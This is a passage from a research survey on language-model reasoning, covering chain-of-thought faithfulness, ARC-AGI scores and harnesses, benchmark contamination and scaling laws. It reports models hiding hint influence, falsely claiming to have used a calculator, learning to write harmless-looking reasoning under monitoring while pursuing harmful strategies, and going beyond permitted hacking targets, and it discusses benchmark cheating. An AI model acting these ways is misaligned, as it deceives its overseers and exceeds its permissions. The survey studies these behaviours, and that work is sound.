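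At the other extreme, the prompt in the running-totals experiment by Sinha and colleagues supplies the method and all the facts, so mistakes can only come from carrying out the method. Most failures in the Tower of Hanoi are probably of this kind too, because models can write the correct program, begin with dozens of correct moves, and do no better when given the algorithm.

But a model can also lose track of a plan partway through. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Tower of Hanoi, each continuing from the other's last moves. The pair began to struggle with only four disks. In most attempts they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Gemini could solve four disks alone, so the pair's difficulty was in recognising which part of the plan came next from a position in the middle. Carrying out a plan in a longer puzzle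 includes doing this repeatedly, so the boundary between the two abilities is less clear than the definitions suggest.

For Sudoku and satisfiability, the available results do not show whether models lack a workable method of search or have one and lose track of their earlier choices. Utsho and colleagues found that models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them, which either explanation could account for.

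The evidence that scaling helps is much stronger for carrying out a known plan than for finding one. Larger models and longer reasoning clearly improve how well a plan is carried out, and a program can often do this part entirely. The best newer models are also better than older ones at finding plans, but none of these studies compared models of different sizes with the same training on puzzles that are short and hard to solve. The improvement could therefore come from size, from reinforcement learning or from more puzzles of this kind in the training data.

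## Whether written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer

Shojaee and colleagues relied on Claude's chain of thought to describe how it searched for solutions to their puzzles. Using a chain this way assumes that it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model reached its answer.

Suppose someone adds the false note "The answer key says 39" to the library problem, whose correct answer is 37. The model writes that a third of 48 is 14, that this leaves 34 books, and that 34 plus 5 is 39. The answer follows from these steps, but the model wrote 14 because it would lead to 39, and never mentions the answer key. Even correct steps may play no part in producing the answer if the model remembers 37 from its training data.

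Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, distinguish between causal dependence, which means that the written steps help to produce the answer, and completeness, which means that they report everything important that influenced it. A complete chain need not describe every operation in the network. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) draws a related distinction between written reasoning that is part of the computation and rationalisation, in which the model reaches an answer first and then produces plausible reasons for it.

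### Tracing the computation inside a model

Researchers can look for the real causes of an answer in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A single neuron's activation is hard to interpret by itself because a neuron usually takes part in many unrelated functions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a replacement for part of the network that is easier to interpret. The replacement has 30 million units called features, of which only a few are active on any given text. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of the features that led to the next word. Because the graph describes the replacement and not Claude itself, they tested it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in Claude.

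Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar sentence about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The intermediate fact therefore affected the answer, although Claude never wrote it down. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route. One successful trace does not show how often models combine facts this way, and their failures on other two-hop questions suggest that they often do not.

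To add 36 and 59, Claude used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92. Another set used a memorised table of single-digit sums to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

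This is good evidence against trusting a model's description of its own methods. It is weaker evidence against trusting chains of thought, because Claude wrote the explanation after giving its one-word answer.

Three other traces did concern steps written before the final answer. In one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph contained no evidence of a calculation. In the last, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's written reasoning ended at the new one. The same change in the square-root problem did not affect the result.

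Lindsey and colleagues report that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the graphs for those prompts capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why Claude attended to the user's suggestion. Tracing can expose a misleading chain of reasoning, but the published cases are successes that the researchers selected, so they provide no estimate of how common such chains are.

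### Planting a hint

A simpler method needs no access to the network. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, select the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues describe an early version in which Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, but never mentioned it in their explanations. Accuracy fell by up to 36%.

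*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the method to reasoning models, adding six kinds of hint to questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain can still be an incomplete account.

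Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Each of 498 questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. One kind of hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Three others presented it as the entry in an answer key, the letter an automatic grader expected, or information from unauthorised access to the key. The sixth moved the wrong option to first place.

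The five hints given in words changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the chains as relying on the hint rather than merely mentioning it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also used another method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Source of the hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
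|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. A keyword search would accept a chain that mentions the opinion and then presents a separate argument for the same option, but Claude might not. It is not obvious which verdict is right, because the chain discloses the hint, yet a reader might well conclude that the argument decided the answer.

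The low rate for the model's earlier answer may be partly due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found that even meaningless text can change some answers, and a model cannot acknowledge a hint that had no effect on it. Moving the wrong option to first place changed only 186 answers in 5,976 attempts. If chance changed about as many answers under the other hints, it would account for nearly 30% of the 650 cases in the first row of the table, and the true rate there could be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The same correction would barely affect the last row. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness.

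R1 acknowledged the hints in 74.8% of Young's cases, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Each rate therefore applies to a model in a particular test and should not be used as a general score for honesty. Even in Young's test, R1 left out the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint had apparently changed its answer.

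Users who read only the final answer see far fewer mentions of the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but part of it may be brevity, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning that came before it.

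In Young's data, the number of parameters active for each token explained only about 7% of the variation in acknowledgement between models. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo 3.1, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training matters more than size. However, in the only family with two models of very different sizes, OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters scored 24 points higher than OLMo 3 with 7 billion. The effect of scaling remains uncertain because the data cover only 12 models from nine families. Newer models can also be harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

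### Hard problems and written steps

Models can often answer multiple-choice questions without writing anything down, so hint experiments may test chains of thought where they are least useful. Defenders of written reasoning reply that a model needs the steps to solve hard problems, so the text must carry real information. The theorems on transformers support this argument, since a transformer cannot perform a long series of dependent operations in a single pass through its layers. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) supports it with experiments on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A weaker model began to solve problems it had previously failed when given part of a chain of thought, and as little as 20% of the chain made a significant difference.

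In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by putting mistakes into correct chains. In the library problem, they might change "a third of 48 is 16" to "a third of 48 is 19", delete everything after it and let the model continue. The model will reach 34 if it relies on the text, and 37 if it ignores or corrects the mistake.

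The nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 followed an inserted mistake 3.9% of the time on GSM8K's school problems and 64.5% of the time on much harder arithmetic. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the rate rose from about 12% to about 78%. Jia and Mu conclude that a model mostly doesn't rely on its written steps when a problem is easy for it, but needs them as problems get harder.

Difficulty accounted for nearly all the explained variation in the statistical analysis, but the kind of mistake also mattered. On the hard arithmetic problems, Gemma followed misleading statements only 18.6% of the time, far less often than it followed wrong numbers. Wrong numbers also had much less effect on logic and counting problems. The strongest evidence that models need their written steps therefore comes from arithmetic, where a later step uses the exact number from an earlier one.

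The reasoning model in the experiment, a seven-billion-parameter version of R1, followed mistakes less often than the others, in no more than 17% of cases on any of the three question sets. The experiment cannot reliably show whether it corrected the mistakes or made little use of the text containing them. Jia and Mu had a model classify the cases in which Gemma had not followed the mistake. Depending on their instructions to that model, the share labelled as silently ignoring the mistake, rather than correcting it, ranged from 4% to 89%. They did not test models with 70 billion parameters or more.

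If the steps are necessary because the problem is hard for the particular model, the defence may also weaken with scale. A problem that a small model can solve only by writing out the steps may be easy for a larger one, whose written reasoning would then reveal less about how it found the answer. The defence would still apply to the hardest problems the larger model can solve.

Even when the answer depends on the steps, the chain may leave out why the model took them. In the library example, the model needed the 14 to reach 39, but it wrote 14 because of the answer key. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their method does not measure whether the text reflects the computation that produced it. Training can make the text reflect that computation less accurately. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers based part of the reinforcement learning reward on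 a check of the written reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking chains while still carrying out harmful strategies.

### Medical, legal and hiring decisions

A mathematician can check a proof by verifying each step, without knowing how its author found it. In medical, legal and hiring judgments, however, the stated reasons may all be true and still not determine the decision, so an influence that the explanation leaves out can change it.

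Suppose a doctor asks a model for a second opinion and mentions a senior colleague's preferred diagnosis. If the model adopts that diagnosis because of the colleague's authority but cites only the patient's symptoms, the doctor will think that two independent assessments agree. Young's questions came from examinations rather than clinics, but the professor's opinion is the same kind of influence. Claude judged that the chains acknowledged relying on it only about half the time.

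Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude handled several simple medical cases. In one, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure and severe pain in her upper abdomen. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances and explained that her condition suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had contributed to this answer. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude recommended asking about chest pain and listed its reasons, but the researchers could not tell from their graph of its computation whether it had weighed the competing diagnoses. A doctor could not see this difference by reading the two explanations alone.

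Many researchers nevertheless treat the written reasoning as a sufficient explanation of the answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, the latest from June 2025, and checked the results for high-stakes fields by hand. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or safety argument depended on the chain being faithful. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 law and finance papers, although 13 papers are too few for a reliable percentage. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who offers a chain as an explanation also test its faithfulness and report the result.

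Barez and colleagues warn that in legal decisions, plausible reasoning can hide biases that a model learned from its training data. A person who appeals can answer only the reasons they were given. Similarly, a hiring model might reject an applicant, citing a lack of management experience, when it would have accepted the same application under another name. If the applicant does lack that experience, neither they nor an auditor will find anything false in the explanation. The employer can find the name's influence by resubmitting the application under another name, the same method as the hint experiment, but this test detects only the influences that someone thinks to vary.

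## Benchmark scores of successive models

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, but researchers can still score the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so they can give it to successive models and see when a weakness disappears. It is harder to tell why, because a score can also rise when a model is trained on similar tasks or given a better harness (the software around the model).

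### Coloured grids with an unstated rule

AI researcher François Chollet created the best-known series of abstract reasoning tests and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run it. AI researchers usually compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected that a developer with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled at a task as they like, which hides how badly the system handles anything new. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test it.

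Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, every input grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell in each row, and the position of the grey cell determines the colour of that entire row in the output. Suppose the examples show that grey on the left gives red, grey in the middle gives yellow and grey on the right gives green. If the grey cells in the new grid are on the left, right and right, the answer is a red row above two green ones. The tasks need only elementary ideas such as counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorising facts should not help.

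*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning program in a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Over the next four years, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score rose to only about 34%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at $20,000 per task. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version of the test, the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they could not reason before answering. These results are evidence against the claim that scaling pre-training is enough for AGI, but they are consistent with the claim that pre-training, reinforcement learning and test-time compute might be enough together.

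ARC-AGI-1 was an imperfect test of what Chollet had in mind. Between them, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search through possible rules. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, made such searches harder by combining several rules in one task. In one, the test-taker has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured objects and put each into the hole with the same shape. People needed 2.7 minutes on average.

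In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per task. It also reports 54% at $30 per task for a system by the company Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model in September 2026, reports a score of 95.0%. At least two people had solved each task, but only 75% of human attempts succeeded, so Astra's score is well above a typical volunteer's.

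### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game introduces its rules, and later levels combine them.

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with the ratio capped at 1.15. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15 in a five-level game. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, while one that finishes only the first level, at the human pace, scores 6.7%. The best model at release scored 0.50%, so the models were not consistently completing even the introductory levels.

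The launch scores depend on the human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when the foundation's baseline was the second-best of ten players. The revised paper uses the median player among those who finished the level, and reports a best score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
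|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | – | – | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | – | – | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* uses the foundation's review of 160 recorded games to describe how the earlier models failed. Claude Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it did not infer that it had to combine them to reproduce a target picture. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on a nonexistent ball and paddle.

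Astra played very differently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it took notes in its own shorthand on the positions of objects and the actions it planned. In the runs where it could keep all its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

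The score does not include the cost of computation. Astra's run on the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score also leaves out the enormous amount of material Astra learned from before its first game. Chollet's original definition of intelligence accounts for prior experience, so this result does not establish that Astra learns as efficiently as a person.

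The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

The steep rise from near zero partly results from how the foundation chooses its tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A benchmark designed around the weaknesses of current models will start with low scores, and those scores can rise quickly while models improve much more slowly on tasks they could already do.

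### Remembering earlier moves

Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness but 99.9% on another, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. On the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and a few short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old text instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

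Many reports then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. The improvement does not depend on depriving the models of memory, because Sol with its reasoning preserved reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, far below Astra's result on the private ones.

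A harness can also contain the solution. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The high score came from a human strategy in the harness that suited only some of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as rejecting harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost.

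By that standard, both of Astra's scores are evidence that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, because neither harness contained those rules. The gap between the scores shows how much the model depends on remembering what it has worked out. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored 96.7% on the adapter, compared with 35.2% on the standard harness. Low effort scored only 17.5% on the standard harness, and ARC Prize does not explain why a little reasoning did worse than none. One possibility is that the model writes fewer useful notes when it reasons in hidden text, and then loses that text.

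The lower score may be better for judging whether the network alone can reason, although the standard harness also returns the model's notes to it. There is good reason to use the higher score to judge what a complete system can do, since a person playing the same games also remembers the previous move. A simple memory closed most of a large gap without any change to the network, which supports the modest claim that AGI could contain a language model along with other components. Strands Agents claims a similar effect for Claude Opus 5, with 99.95% on its own harness, but this score is self-reported and not official.

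### Practice on similar puzzles

Even when a private test set stops a model from memorising the answers, a developer can still train it on thousands of similar tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple way to do this for the older grid puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, uses a program to check the solutions, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats. Millions of these puzzles may cover the whole range so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test.

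The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code. This shows that Gemini had learned about ARC puzzles in training, but not how much that raised its score.

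In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 task can use the rule in other ways. They asked five models to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair of their own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. In the example with the grey cells, working backwards from a red row above two green ones gives grey cells on the left, right and right. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84% and 89% of the tasks in the usual way. The five models passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks, depending on the model.

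Part of this fall is arithmetic. If its mistakes are independent, a model that passes each of five tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). More importantly, models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then contradicted it in another test. They also passed different tasks from one run to the next. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, with only 146 tasks in common.

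On 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote, the five models passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. These scores are very low, but most of the models used low reasoning effort, and nobody measured how often people would pass all five tests. The researchers required only that at least one team member other than a task's author could solve it in the usual way. The models did not include Opus 5 or Astra.

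Similar doubts apply to the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose format was public before Anthropic developed Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved much less over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game with common mechanics, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on this genre of game, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Astra also appeared months after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public.

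Even without such training, success at one kind of puzzle may not carry over to other work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for a class of abstract puzzles rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize partly accepts this criticism. Its games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike many other problems, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

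### Mathematics, expert questions and long tasks

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of difficult mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. On version 2 of Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Opus 5. Solving such a problem normally takes many steps that build on one another, so these scores are hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot reason in several steps. However, the program checks only the final answer, not the argument behind it.

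The ranking is different on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. With tools, Astra scored 57.2%, behind Fable 5.1 (65.0%) and Opus 5 (63.6%). The test mixes specialist knowledge with reasoning, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model did not know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing company's account of its methods, now lists the original exam among its older evaluations and uses HLE-Diamond in its main index.

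METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates how long a task takes a skilled person to the model's chance of completing it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore be expected to fail half of two-hour tasks, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in most jobs.

A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. If the model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For the model with a two-hour 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is about 39 minutes and the 99% horizon is less than two minutes. Real tasks do not follow this formula exactly, but it shows why a model can have an impressive 50% horizon and still need constant supervision.

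The estimates are least reliable for the strongest models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need tasks that it often fails, but very long tasks are scarce because each one takes a skilled person so long to do. If a model completes seven of the ten longest tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be from about 35% to 93%. The length at which it fails half the time could therefore be shorter than those tasks or much longer.

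### Faulty questions, selective results and cheating

If a tenth of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect solver should score about 90%, and a score of 97% would be a reason to suspect that the model had memorised the key. Mistakes are easy to make even in careful work. Apple's researchers marked models down for failing to solve impossible river crossings, and the makers of ARC-AGI-2 found wrong cells in a few of their example grids. Beger and colleagues warn that some of their "faulty" pairs may fit another rule that also explains the examples.

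Companies can also choose which results to report. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. This makes little difference for Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 adapter, where all six effort levels scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. On the standard harness, the scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a customer who chooses a lower effort setting could see far worse performance than the table shows. The low-effort run on that harness also cost more, at $38,166 compared with $26,098 at maximum effort. In a report of 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work. However, the company did publish several comparisons that Astra lost, including Humanity's Last Exam.

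Test conditions may differ even between models in the same table. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code and avoid unnecessary test files. The company says it did not tune the instruction to the test. Claude Fable 5 still scored slightly higher than Astra.

A model may also cheat, for example by finding a hidden answer or attacking the computer that keeps the score. Success achieved this way is not evidence of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure, so testers have to read the record of what the model did as well as the score. OpenAI tested for related behaviour by giving models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checking whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.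 OpenAI designed and ran this test on its own models, and Astra's result does not rule out cheating in other tests.

### Problems without an answer key

Contamination is less of a concern for problems with no known answer. OpenAI published two results about prime numbers when it announced Astra. For more than a decade, the strongest known result on small gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. The other result improved a term, unchanged for over 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

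OpenAI released the proofs with material for checking them. Because mathematicians can check every step, a proof is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. If the proofs are correct, Astra contributed to a long chain of valid inferences that did not exist in its training data. But OpenAI chose which results to publish, and a success rate cannot be calculated from two successes alone. The phrase "helped establish" also does not specify how much of the work people did.

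Many research questions have no proof to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training examples. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

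The reviewers rejected both agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and several of their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But they gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

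The agents carried out long sequences of technical steps successfully but misjudged what a result showed and when to start again, which is a different weakness from losing track of a calculation. A possible reason, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, is that current reasoning models do best where training can reward them using an exact check of correctness. The value of a research idea can't be checked this way, unlike a program or a mathematical answer.

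Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The harness was probably not the main cause of the mistakes, because GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same ones on one of the questions when it used OpenAI's own software. The study did not test Opus 5 or Astra, so its results do not describe the strongest models now available.

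One remedy would be to have another model judge the work. The agents asked for such reviews, and their own reviewing program rejected every draft over some fifteen rounds of revision, often for the same reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the missing reward for reinforcement learning. However, both papers were poor, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewing program would have recognised a good one.

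## Measurements of what scaling improves

To measure the effect of scaling, researchers train many models that differ only in size, data or computation, and plot the results. The scores of successive commercial models do not isolate this effect, because those models also differ in other ways. For pre-training, researchers usually plot the loss, which is the average next-token error over a text. The error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A lower loss means better predictions.

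Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a power law as model size, data or computation grows. In a power law, every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The results suggested that developers with ten times the computation should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Several companies then trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens each.

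In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, they found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters and which developers lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, whatever the run's length, and this made training on less data look less effective than it is.

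To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computation as training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and developers adopted its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb.

### Diminishing returns in loss

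Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model with unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

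Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the five constants. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a tenfold increase in both size and data requires a hundred times the computation. With the corrected constants, the formula gives these losses:

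| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computation | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1 | 2.173 | 11.4% |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 10,000 | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.848 | 15.8% |
| No limit | No limit | – | 1.817 | 16.2% |

The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities. Successive hundredfold increases in computation lower the loss by 0.20, 0.09 and 0.04. Each reduction is about 44% of the one before.

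The lower rows are far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to fit the formula, so their values are uncertain. The correction, for example, raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 because the original fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants. That difference of 0.12 is larger than the whole gain from enlarging Chinchilla and its data tenfold.

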